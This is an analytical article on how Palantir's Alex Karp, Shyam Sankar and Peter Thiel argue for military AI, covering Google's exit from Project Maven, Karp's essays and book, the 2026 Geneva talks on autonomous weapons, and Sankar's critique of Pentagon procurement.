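# Palantir's leaders Alex Karp, Shyam Sankar and Peter Thiel on military AI

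## Palantir, its three leaders and the quarrel over Google, 2003–2019

Palantir Technologies is an American company that makes software for handling large amounts of data. Its customers include armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary businesses. Five people founded it in 2003, including Alex Karp, now its chief executive, and Peter Thiel, its chairman. Karp, Thiel and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, are prominent advocates of military AI. They think Western technology companies should build AI for defence, and they oppose slowing AI down while China continues. Karp and Thiel made much of their early case in 2019, in a quarrel over Google. Google had given up a Pentagon AI contract the year before, after its staff protested, and both men thought this was badly wrong.

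### The three men and their interests

Palantir first wrote software for American intelligence agencies to use in counterterrorism, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Michael Posner, in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct*, lists Thiel and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, among the early investors.

Karp has been chief executive since 2005. He holds a law degree from Stanford, where he met Thiel, and a doctorate in social theory from Frankfurt. Thiel chairs the board. Sankar, who is not a founder, holds the senior technical post. The founders have unusually firm control of the company. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that raises the combined vote of Thiel, Karp and a third founder, Stephen Cohen, to just under half in elections of directors, although the three and their affiliates own only about 7 per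 cent of the stock.

Thiel had other interests in the dispute. According to Palantir's *Board of Directors* page, he sat on the board of Facebook (now Meta) from 2005 to 2022. Facebook competed with Google for advertising. He was one of the first investors in DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014. He is also a partner in Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that was the first institutional investor in both Palantir and SpaceX, a rocket company that launches satellites for the US military.

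### What Palantir's military software does

Palantir's main product for armed forces and intelligence agencies is Gotham. An army collects drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted messages and the positions of its own units in many separate systems that are rarely compatible. Gotham combines this data in near real time, so staff at a headquarters or in the field can work from one picture of the battlefield. Analysts use it to pass their findings to the people who act on them, and commanders use it to plan and monitor missions.

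Palantir joins scattered records through what it calls its Ontology. This is a map of an organisation that turns the records into recognisable things, such as a vehicle or a unit, and links each to the rules that apply to it and the actions a user can take. Access controls follow each piece of data from its source into any analysis that uses it, which is important when some of the data is secret.

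Building Palantir's software is a different business from building an AI model, which is a program that has learned from examples to do something, such as recognise trucks in drone footage or write text. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which it began deploying in 2023, connects customers' data to language models that other companies supply. One supplier is Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, reports that the two companies still work together.

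Palantir's software works in the middle of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. It is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, since it carries and fires nothing, but it affects what an officer sees and how quickly. If a model marks a shape in a video frame as a probable missile launcher, software of this kind can put the mark on a map beside an intercepted message and last week's satellite image, and help the officer choose an aircraft to strike it. The officer still makes the decision, and the aircraft carries out the attack. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir later built for this work, takes its name from the programme that Google left.

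### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to military imagery. Its first task was to develop computer vision software that would pick out objects in drone video so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Google worked on that software under contract.

More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, which opened with the claim that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Fox Business, *Peter Thiel*, 2019). They asked the company to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Some employees resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, and it then issued ethical guidelines for its AI work (Gordon, *Palantir’s CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers*, 2023).

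Palantir took on the work, according to Fortune (2026). When a CNBC interviewer asked Karp about this in January 2020, he would not confirm it but said he would be very proud if it were true, the technology site Input reported. In a later essay, Sankar described Google's exit as a move to "quell an internal revolt".

### Thiel's case against Google

In an interview at Davos in January 2019, Karp called the refusal of defence contracts a "loser position" that an average person could not make sense of, as CNBC reported in *Palantir CEO rips his Silicon Valley peers* (2019). He was criticising the industry's judgement and nerve. Six months later, Thiel questioned Google's loyalty.

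At the National Conservatism Conference in July 2019, Thiel asked three questions about Google, which Gruber (2019) quotes. He asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's "Manhattan Project for AI", meaning DeepMind. He asked whether Google's senior managers thought Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated them. Then he asked whether this was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with China's military and not with America's, reasoning that spies would steal whatever they did not hand over. Business Insider reported that he wanted the FBI and the CIA to investigate.

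Thiel's last question assumed that Google was working with the Chinese military, but he gave no evidence of this, and Google denied it. President Trump promised that his agencies would look into the claim. His treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, then said that he and Trump had met Google's chief executive and found no sign of such work, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

The essay that followed on 1 August, *Good for Google, Bad for America* (Thiel, 2019), published in The New York Times, is more careful. It leaves out the claims about spies and work for the Chinese army, and reduces the charge against Google from near-treason to naivety.

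When Thiel invested in DeepMind in 2010, its founder Demis Hassabis was calling the company a Manhattan Project for AI. Thiel took this for a figure of speech, but came to think that foreign governments had taken it literally. In his view, DeepMind had worked for three times as long as the original Manhattan Project without clearly getting any closer to artificial general intelligence, a machine to rival human minds. He thought the AI tools that did work were mundane ones for computer vision and data analysis, which an army could use to gain an edge in intelligence or break through defences in cyberwarfare. He therefore expected generals to be the first users of the new tools. His main claim was flatly that "A.I. is a military technology", though he granted that it is "dual use", with civilian as well as military applications.

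Thiel wrote that Xi Jinping added "civil-military fusion" to the Communist Party's constitution in 2017, a principle that obliges researchers in China to share all their work with the People's Liberation Army. He argued that a foreign company there cannot know whom it is helping, and quoted Ash Carter, defence secretary under President Obama, who had made the same point the month before.

Google opened an AI lab in Beijing in 2017 and gave up Maven in 2018. On Thiel's premises, the first decision gave the Chinese army access to useful research and the second denied similar help to the American military. Either might be defensible alone, but he called the combination "shocking". He attributed it to the provincialism of a comfortable enclave that knew little about China, which he also saw in Google's talk of benefits without borders. The rest of the essay makes the same complaint about Wall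 Street, which Thiel said had profited from decades of trade deficits while American wages stagnated and industry moved to China.

### The replies to Thiel

Thiel's account of China was partly right but overstated. The Los Angeles Times noted that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets the government order any person or organisation to hand over information and technology for national security. That power is weaker than a rule that all research passes to the army automatically, but no company with a lab in Beijing can promise that the government will never demand its research. Fox Business, summarising the essay, went further than Thiel and described the party principle as a law requiring the sharing. Kara Frederick, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejected Thiel's language of patriotism but agreed that companies should re-examine their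 research partnerships in China.

Her colleague Elsa Kania objected that Google's AI work in China did not amount to direct support for the military. Many Chinese firms, she said, were themselves reluctant to work with the military because they were competing hard for commercial business. Huang Yasheng of MIT accepted that civil-military fusion existed but still opposed a break with China. He wanted safeguards, and thought Americans would lose what influence they had over Chinese practice if they left.

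A deeper disagreement is over what kind of technology AI is. If it is general-purpose, like electricity, then calling it military tells us little about any particular piece of research, and an army gains from it only after slow changes in equipment, training and organisation. ChinAI's 2026 newsletter *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that diffusion is slow, disputing Anthropic's claim that a government could field new AI capabilities in weeks. The same argument weakens Thiel's complaint about Beijing, because basic research would take years to reach Chinese units. It does less to support Google's decision to leave Project Maven, and may even count against it. If the hard part is putting AI to use, Google's engineers could have made the most difference on Maven, which existed for that purpose. Thiel himself wavered on how to classify AI. At the Reagan National Defense Forum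 in December 2019, he called it a military technology, "or at least" a dual-use one, according to FedScoop's *The ‘silver lining’ in the fallout between Google and Project Maven*. The dual-use claim is much easier to defend, but it does not by itself make a civilian lab a military matter.

His forecast about general AI has also held up poorly. Palantir now connects language models to the data of its customers, including governments, and these models are much more general than the narrow tools he had in mind in 2019.

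Other critics worried about describing AI development as a race. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has argued, in CSET's summary, that an arms race implies a finish line and a winner, and that AI has neither. A government that believes in a finish line will treat any pause for safety as helping its rival, and the rival, hearing the same talk, has reason to hurry too. Karp plainly believes in something like a finish line. In the January 2020 interview he called military AI "a zero-sum thing" in which the country with the most powerful AI sets the rules.

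The quarrel was also about loyalty. Frederick thought that recourse against the government's requests was about as American as anything could be, and several experts interviewed by the Los Angeles Times saw the freedom to refuse as the main difference between the American and Chinese systems. Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google over a planned censored search engine for China, argued that civilians have a right not to contribute to any weapons system. Thiel disagreed. At the December forum he said that between the United States and China it is "always the ethical decision" to work with the US government. On the same panel Mike Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, questioned how representative Google was of the industry, given that 60 companies had applied for his latest AI project.

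Thiel's interests drew the sharpest comment. The Times first described him only as "an entrepreneur and investor", and Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* pointed out that he sat on the board of Google's main advertising rival and had founded a company with a lucrative Pentagon contract. The Times then added both facts to his byline. (Gizmodo disclosed that Thiel had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company.) The omission was a fault, but it doesn't affect whether his argument was right. His interest was also not simple. Palantir gained from Google's absence because it picked up the work, but it stood to gain from the essay if engineers and investors came to regard military contracts as honourable.

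### Karp's essay on who should decide

Karp also faced a revolt by his own staff. In August, Dwoskin and MacMillan (2019) reported in *The war inside Palantir* that more than 200 Palantir employees had signed a letter to him about the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports undocumented immigrants. Karp responded in The Washington Post in September, addressing both immigration and Maven.

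Karp writes mainly about who should have the authority to make policy, and hardly mentions China or military advantage. He argues that immigration is a political problem for elected officials and judges to settle. Because the largest internet companies have almost monopolistic power, he says, their unelected executives are in effect making policy when they drop a government contract under pressure from activists. He thinks any moral stand they take is also tainted, because they weigh their beliefs together with their business interests. Karp does not fault the Google workers who objected to Maven. He blames the executives who gave way, and compares them with Marines who deploy whether or not they agree with the mission. He does not think he should have the authority to make such policy either.

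Karp sets two limits on this duty in the essay: no company should have to work for the government, and no leader should knowingly let customers use a product illegally. The first is hard to reconcile with his verdict on Google. If a company may decline all government work, it is not obvious why it may not decline some. Karp's reply is that the wrong lies in taking lucrative contracts while fending the government off. That is a fair complaint about opportunism, but it does not show that Google usurped anyone's power. What happened next suggests that it did not, since the Pentagon kept its programme and found another contractor. Karp's argument would be stronger if only one company could do the work.

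Posner, who directs a centre on business and human rights at New York University, criticised the second limit. He replied that Palantir has to obey the law, but that it also chooses its customers and has to answer for the harm that follows from that choice. TriplePundit, a site about corporate responsibility, objected to Karp's comparison with the Marines. It argued that military law obliges Marines to refuse manifestly illegal orders, so even they have to exercise some judgement, and that a company is not under military orders.

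Karp later widened the complaint about Silicon Valley in *The Technological Republic*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska. Under the rule he had already set out in his 2019 essay, Palantir would have to accept a vote by Congress to restrict military AI. Thiel's essay makes no such commitment, and its argument would stand even after such a vote because it rests on what China will do with AI.

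## Karp's case for AI weapons, 2023–2026

Karp's 2019 essay dealt mainly with who should make policy, but in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a July 2023 essay for The New York Times, he compared AI to the atomic bomb and urged American engineers to build AI weapons (Karp, 2023). He uses the term broadly, for weapons and military systems that depend on AI, whether or not a person approves each strike. Much of the essay reappears in his 2025 book, which Palantir summarized in 22 points in April 2026.

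### The Oppenheimer essay

Karp thinks computer scientists now face a choice similar to the one physicists faced over the atomic bomb, this time about a technology whose power nobody yet grasps. He quotes two remarks by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer told an audience at MIT in 1947 that the physicists "have known sin". He also told a government panel that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards.

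Karp concedes that AI poses considerable danger. He writes that even the people who build large language models do not know how or why they work. He was struck by an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Earlier models had failed at this task, but GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and placing the laptop on top. Karp mentions an open letter with more than 33,000 signatures that asked for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI, and an essay in Time whose author expected such AI to kill everyone on Earth. He calls these concerns "not unjustified" and accepts that putting increasingly autonomous software into weapons "necessarily brings risks".

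Karp therefore wants technical barriers and regulation to limit the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to power grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks. He also wants systems that let human operators and algorithms work together, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". These proposals are sensible but very brief. Karp does not explain who would write the rules. Nor does he explain how an army could build AI into its targeting while keeping it from acting by itself inside a defence network, which is the hard part for a company that sells targeting software.

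Karp still rejects a halt, mainly because he thinks rivals would carry on: "Our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates." He argues that a country that hesitates would lose hard power, the ability to coerce by military or economic force, and that democracies cannot prevail by moral appeal alone. He quotes the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1960s that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". Karp also distrusts the people asking for a halt, because Silicon Valley's leaders had spent years presenting software as humanity's salvation, and he suspects that some of them do not trust the public to weigh the risks.

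Karp's argument does not quite answer the open letter, which by his own description asked for a short pause on more advanced models. The pause would not have taken away the Palantir software that armies were already using for target selection and mission planning. It might have reduced the West's lead in the next models, a serious loss if those models matter in war, but Karp does not show that six months would have made the difference. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, allowed that China's progress might justify closer ties between the industry and the military, but pointed out that the "knockout evidence" was not public. He also worried that technology firms with close military ties would be in an awkward position in Europe if allied governments there came to see the United States as less friendly.

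### *The Technological Republic*

Karp's co-author, Nicholas Zamiska, is Palantir's head of corporate affairs. Their book came out in February 2025 and soon topped the New York Times bestseller list, according to Stanford Law School's *In Print*.

In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska begin with a history they think Silicon Valley has conveniently forgotten. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division made the first primitive personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The Air Force supported the research behind Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might work together. Two years later he joined the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, which later developed the precursors of the internet.

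In Karp and Zamiska's account, both partners then lost interest. The government retreated from large research projects, and the best engineers went into online advertising, shopping, social media and food delivery. Karp and Zamiska partly blame the market, which "often fails to deliver what is most needed at the right time". They also blame the timidity of engineers who would rather build another app than risk their friends' disapproval by working for the military. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Alex Karp’s Technopolitik* (2025) notes that their targets include Steve Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg and Google. Quillette's review, *Deprograming Patriotism*, finds the case for the industry's duty compelling and treats the book as an extension of Thiel's 2019 essay on Google. It also admires the book's mix of hostility to "market triumphalism" and open support for the American system.

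As a remedy, Karp and Zamiska propose a new Manhattan Project, though not for more nuclear weapons, as they explain in an excerpt for The Free Press. They expect that swarms of drones will soon be able to find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons, and think that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software. Yet the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 per cent of a proposed budget of $886 billion. *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty* (Hartung, 2025) quotes a passage in which they go well beyond catching up and call for the United States and its allies to "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated AI for the battlefield.

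Karp and Zamiska are much less clear about how the industry and the state should come together. Tanner Greer, in *Book Notes*, mostly accepts their description of Silicon Valley but calls the book "by far the most disappointing" he had read that year. He points to the industrialists and politicians who, in his view, governed America between 1870 and 1930. They had a political coalition, a shared source of wealth, and their own schools, universities and family ties. Karp and Zamiska propose nothing comparable. "Sectors and states are abstractions," Greer writes; "what must be fused are people." He also complains that they call for reasserting national values without naming any. This is a little unfair, since they name individual rights and fairness. But they treat these as uncontroversial, ask what else Americans share, and leave the question open.

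### The 22 points

In April 2026 Palantir posted a summary of the book on X, where it had 32 million views within days, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, opens by arguing that the engineering elite owes a debt and has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". In points 4 and 5, which come almost word for word from the 2023 essay and the book, Palantir argues that "hard power in this century will be built on software" and that AI weapons are coming in any case, so the only open question is "who will build them and for what purpose". In point 12, Palantir turns to deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the adversary that it would fail or leave it worse off. Palantir writes that the atomic age is ending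 and "a new era of deterrence built on A ...".

In Point 7, Palantir gives engineers a different reason to help, a duty to soldiers. When a Marine wants a better rifle, it argues, "we should build it", and the same goes for software. Palantir thinks a country can equip its soldiers fully while still debating whether to fight at all. That works well enough for rifles, but targeting software affects how many targets an army can strike and how much time anyone spends checking each one, so an engineer who objects to the way an army is fighting may be objecting to the software itself.

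Two further points concern who should bear arms. In point 15, Palantir argues that "the postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone", on the grounds that German weakness is harming Europe and that Japanese pacifism could shift the balance of power in Asia. In point 6, it proposes universal national service, so that the country fights its next war only "if everyone shares in the risk and the cost". This proposal is hard to reconcile with the drone swarms. Hartung warns that governments may go to war more readily when few of their own soldiers are in danger. If shared risk makes a country careful, as Palantir seems to believe, then weapons that remove the risk will make it less careful.

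Most critics attacked points other than the weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a point ranking some cultures above others drew the most scrutiny, partly because Palantir supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Some on the left accused Karp of wanting a technofascist dystopia. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, found Greer's criticism from the right more insightful. The charge of fascism doesn't address Karp's two main arguments, that the industry owes a debt and that AI weapons will be a deterrent.

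### Palantir's stake

An obvious objection is that Karp sells what he recommends. *Alex Karp's War for the West*, The New Republic's review, called the book little more than "a gussied-up exercise in industry P.R.", and Hartung expects the policy to bring Palantir and similar firms billions of dollars.

Karp anticipated this in 2023. He wrote that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", but that its interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned", and that it had never done business in Russia. In the book, he and Zamiska add that "purity comes at a cost", because the people who build important technology have a responsibility to defend their views in public. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks executives should keep quiet, but it does less to show that the interests are aligned. The country gains from a large AI weapons programme only if the threat is about as serious as Karp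 believes, whereas Palantir gains from the contracts either way.

The company's share price makes the problem worse. By The New Republic's figures, investors in mid-February 2025 valued Palantir at about half as much as the five traditional defence giants combined, although it had barely 1 per cent of their revenue. That valuation makes sense only if software comes to dominate war, which is the book's central forecast. Karp may be right, but his confidence is weak evidence for the forecast.

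### What Silicon Valley owes

Karp and Zamiska are right that modern Silicon Valley grew out of Cold War defence spending, and even The New Republic's reviewer accepts this. But the reviewer calls the moral debt they derive from that history "question-begging".

The government spent much of this money on missiles and satellite cameras, which it received, and none of it was a loan to Silicon Valley. Today's engineers inherited the benefits without asking for them, as did everyone else who uses the internet, and people normally pay for such benefits through taxes. Karp could reply that the founders owe more because they gained more, and he does dwell on their fortunes. That is a reasonable argument for founders contributing more, but it hardly applies to a junior programmer who would rather not work on targeting.

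Engineers could also repay a debt to the country without building weapons. In November 1944 President Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, about applying the lessons of war science in peacetime. Karp and Zamiska recount this and list public health among Roosevelt's aims. When they complain about neglected work, they mention medicine and education alongside the military. By their own reasoning, an engineer who left an advertising company to work on vaccines would have repaid the debt. Hartung would rather direct the talent to pandemic prevention and affordable alternatives to fossil fuels.

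Karp and Zamiska have a better argument for weapons in particular. They say engineers who refuse military work enjoy a peace that depends on the military's "credible threat of force". This complaint about free riding has some merit, but dentists enjoy the same peace, and nobody thinks they must help build drones. If Karp is right about AI and war, software engineers differ from dentists because the country needs their skills for its defence. So the duty to build weapons depends on the argument about deterrence, and the history of state funding adds little to it.

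The debt can also be understood as loyalty. *Technological Nationalism*, a review in First Things, says people attempt great things out of love and devotion, not to improve their résumés, and welcomes the book as a call to renew the nation. Such loyalty does not require anyone to work out who paid for what. It also does not settle what to build, since a loyal citizen may think a particular war is a mistake. Karp wrote in 2019 that no company should have to work for the government. His "affirmative obligation" is consistent with that only if it is a matter of conscience that each engineer weighs against other duties.

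### Can AI weapons deter as the bomb did?

Karp argues that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever the West does, so the West must build better ones to deter them. According to the book, as quoted in The New Republic, an ethical society's weapon will deter an enemy only if it is "far more powerful" than the enemy's.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Deterrence came to depend on each country being able to destroy the other even after a first strike, and extra superiority mattered less. Hartung points out that nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and that past predictions of permanent American superiority were wishful thinking. He likewise calls exclusive control of military AI "a dream", because China has plenty of money and technical talent.

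AI should be even harder to monopolise than the bomb. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants to make, while a thief can copy software almost for free. The low price that Karp and Zamiska advertise is also a problem for their argument, because if drone swarms are cheap for the United States, many poorer countries will be able to afford them too.

AI weapons are also harder to count. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers. From 1972, the superpowers signed treaties that capped their arsenals, and later treaties allowed inspections. An inspector could count drones, but the software that makes them effective can change overnight. This difficulty matters for deterrence even without a treaty. Karp quotes Schelling's remark that violence has to be "anticipated" to coerce anyone. A government that keeps its best software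 secret gives its rivals little to anticipate, while one that reveals it helps them find a countermeasure, so AI might do little to prevent battles even if it helps win them.

The bomb also deterred because it was horrifying, and no country has used one in war since 1945, while armies use AI in ordinary fighting. Karp and Zamiska say that American military supremacy in general, as well as the bomb, helped keep the long peace between the great powers. Hartung thinks luck contributed to that peace as much as design did.

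Some of Hartung's other objections are weaker. He lists earlier technologies that were supposed to bring easy victory, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to Ronald Reagan's missile shield, and concludes that AI will do no better, but a few disappointments cannot establish that. His point about speed is more serious. He argues that the drive to destroy targets as fast as possible will push armies to let software make the decisions, and he quotes Frank Kendall, air force secretary under President Biden: "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." If Kendall is right, the arms race that Karp wants to win would weaken the human control Karp asked for in 2023.

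None of this shows that the West can safely stop building AI weapons. If China can match American ones, it can also overtake a country that gives them up, and a clear weakness could invite attack. That is enough to justify building the weapons, but Karp needs a much stronger argument for a Manhattan Project to gain exclusive control, and the history of nuclear weapons counts against it. In public, he has mostly responded to opponents with defiance. In May 2024, during student encampments against the war in Gaza, he called the protesters "war activists" and said of his own side, "We are the peace activists."

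### Would adversaries pause?

Karp ends the 2023 essay with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb. The New Republic's reviewer objects that the book cites the letter without mentioning that Einstein later called it the "one great mistake in my life". Einstein had feared a German bomb, and Germany never came close to building one. He could not have known that in 1939, so the letter was reasonable at the time, but it is an odd precedent for certainty about what a rival will do.

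A meeting in Geneva in November 2026 partly tested Karp's forecast. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, considered rules for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. After talks that ran into the early morning of 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They left open whether it would be binding.

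Russia's conduct fits Karp's forecast well. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. China, the rival that most worries Palantir's leaders, had declined to sign even a nonbinding declaration on military AI at an earlier summit in Spain, BTW Media reported. Binding rules would also be hard to enforce, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without a person's approval, and an inspector who examines it on the ground may not be able to tell which way its owner will use it.

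But the United States also refused to sign in Spain, and it joined Russia in voting against two UN resolutions on military AI, one of which passed a committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Karp's sentence "Adversaries will not pause" makes American policy sound like a response to other countries' choices, but the United States was one of the countries choosing in Geneva. Officials in Moscow or Beijing could say the same thing about Washington, and it would be just as true.

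The proposal in Geneva was also much milder than the halt that Karp rejects. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted to start negotiating limits on machines that kill without human control or accountability. An army could accept such limits and still use AI to sort intelligence, plan missions and suggest targets to an officer. The limits are close to Karp's demand that the machine stay subordinate to people. He has also written that a credible threat of force is often "the foundation of any effective negotiation". The nuclear powers eventually used their strength to negotiate treaties. The United States already has that strength in AI weapons, but it opposed binding rules in Geneva.

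## Sankar on weapons buying and AI-assisted targeting, 2024–2026

While Karp argues that engineers should build AI weapons, Sankar has written mostly about the Pentagon as a customer. In *The Defense Reformation*, published in October 2024, he argues that the Pentagon's way of buying weapons has ruined the industry that supplies them. Since the war with Iran began in February 2026, he has also defended AI-assisted targeting, notably on CBS's "Face the Nation" in October 2026.

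### The only customer

*The Defense Reformation* is a set of 18 theses modeled on Martin Luther's attack on the Catholic Church. Its main claim is that the Pentagon is a monopsony, the only buyer in its market. A company that designs a fighter jet can sell it to the US government, or to an ally if the government agrees, but to hardly anyone else. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Sankar (2025) said that the Pentagon uses this position to impose overly detailed requirements and five-year plans, and that its suppliers have grown "bloated and uncompetitive".

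Sankar dates the damage to a 1993 Pentagon dinner, since nicknamed the Last Supper, where the defence secretary told the 51 main contractors that they would not all survive the cuts after the Cold War; five are left. He objects less to the mergers than to the split they caused between the defence industry and the rest of the economy. Chrysler once made missiles as well as cars, and General Mills, the cereal company, made guidance systems. Before the Berlin Wall fell, he writes, only 6 per cent of defence spending went to companies that specialised in defence, compared with 86 per cent now.

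These figures are a little imprecise. According to the note on his chart, the percentages cover only major weapon systems, which are part of the defence budget. He also writes that the government cut defence spending by 67 per cent. That is about right for weapons procurement between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, but it is about double the fall in the total defence budget.

Sankar especially dislikes cost-plus contracts, in which the government repays a contractor's costs and adds a fee. A company gains little by finishing such a contract early and cheaply. His favourite contrast is SpaceX, which developed a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. In Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change*, he says reaching orbit with the reusable Starship costs $10 to $20 per kilogram, though his own treatise marks that figure as an estimate.

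Sankar also cites Boeing's troubled Starliner spacecraft as evidence that the old contractors cannot compete, but NASA bought Starliner at a fixed price, which complicates his case. The fixed price protected taxpayers, because Boeing had to absorb large losses, but it did not give NASA a reliable spacecraft on time.

### Competing programmes

Sankar wants the parts of the defence department to compete with each other, since the country cannot have several such departments. He would let the armed services run overlapping programmes, and give the combatant commands, the headquarters that fight wars, about 5 per cent of the budget to spend on whichever product they prefer. He wants officials to be able to move money between projects within two months instead of two years. He would also keep good officers in charge of a programme until it is finished, as the Navy did with Hyman Rickover, who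 directed its nuclear reactors for over thirty years.

Sankar's main precedent is the missile programme of the early Cold War. He told Defense One that the United States had four competing programmes when it was developing submarine-launched missiles, and that this proved cheaper and faster than having one. But the country also paid to develop and deploy both the Army's Jupiter and the Air Force's Thor, which had similar ranges. Weapons programmes have budgets, workforces and supporters in Congress, so they are harder to end than a product that customers can stop buying. Competition between them saves money only if someone is willing to cancel the losers.

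Sankar's comparison with China has a similar weakness. His chart shows that five large American contractors earn an average of 73 per cent of their revenue from defence, against 27 per cent for five Chinese ones. He thinks the Chinese companies' consumer products subsidise their weapons, as American cars and cereal once did. The Chinese companies show that an arms maker can benefit from civilian business, which is part of his argument, but they are state-owned conglomerates and therefore weak evidence for free markets.

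One of the remedies is already law. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies to prefer commercial products where these meet their needs. Sankar calls this preference "the most violated law in the land". In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for violating it by planning to develop a new intelligence system without properly checking whether it could buy one. Palantir won, an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018, and the Army chose Palantir for part of the work in 2019. The case supports Sankar's complaint that officials ignored a sensible rule, but it also shows how directly his company profits when they follow it.

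### Factories as a deterrent

Sankar told the Senate that "the flow of mass production is the deterrent", rather than the stockpile. Karp, by contrast, expects deterrence to come from weapons far more powerful than the enemy's. Sankar cites Ukraine, where ten weeks of fighting used up ten years' production of munitions. He writes that in a major war the United States would have only days' worth of ammunition and weapons on hand.

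Sankar's 2026 book, *Mobilize*, extends the argument to American industry as a whole. At its launch in March, he said the United States had "lost deterrence" and asked why its companies had become so uninterested in freedom after the Cold War, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026). In Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*, he expresses pride in the weapons used against Iran but warns that the country is dangerously unprepared for a long war. In Fox Business' *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries*, he calls the factory floor "the other element of deterrence" and cites Palantir's work on Navy shipbuilding as an example of software's role there.

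Sankar goes too far when he calls stockpiles "irrelevant". The war in Ukraine shows that a country that cannot replace its weapons will struggle in a long war, but the war he fears most, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, might be over in weeks. If American missiles ran out after a few days, a factory that could replace them by the following year would do little to help Taiwan. When deciding whether to invade, a Chinese government that expected a quick victory would look first at the size of the American stockpile.

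### Reforms, contracts and a commission

The Trump administration has adopted much of this agenda. An executive order of April 2025 told the Pentagon to look first to commercial products. In August the Pentagon abolished its central process for approving weapons requirements, and in November it announced new executives who would each oversee a group of related programmes, with more freedom to move money among them. Sankar cannot take all the credit, because official commissions had often studied the same problems, as Defense One notes. The Pentagon still uses cost-plus contracts for some of its largest projects. But in July 2026 Sankar said that it had accelerated its adoption of new technology, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Talks Defense Tech Adoption* (2026).

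Palantir's government and commercial business both grew in the same period. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, by $795 million. That summer the Army merged 75 contracts into a single agreement that lets it spend up to $10 billion over ten years, without committing it to that amount. The Navy followed in December with a $448 million shipbuilding project. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Palantir (2026) announced in November that its total quarterly revenue had risen by 96 per cent in a year, and its US commercial revenue by 148 per cent.

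Maven's new status is hard to reconcile with *The Defense Reformation*. Sankar told Defense One in 2024 that he wanted to take Maven into every service, and noted approvingly that the push was coming from the office of the defence secretary. If that succeeds, the Army, Navy and Air Force will plan strikes with one company's software, bought centrally by the Pentagon. Sankar could fairly say that Maven won its place because officers liked it, but the old contractors also won their places at first. By his own theory, Palantir will stay good only if the Pentagon keeps paying for a rival.

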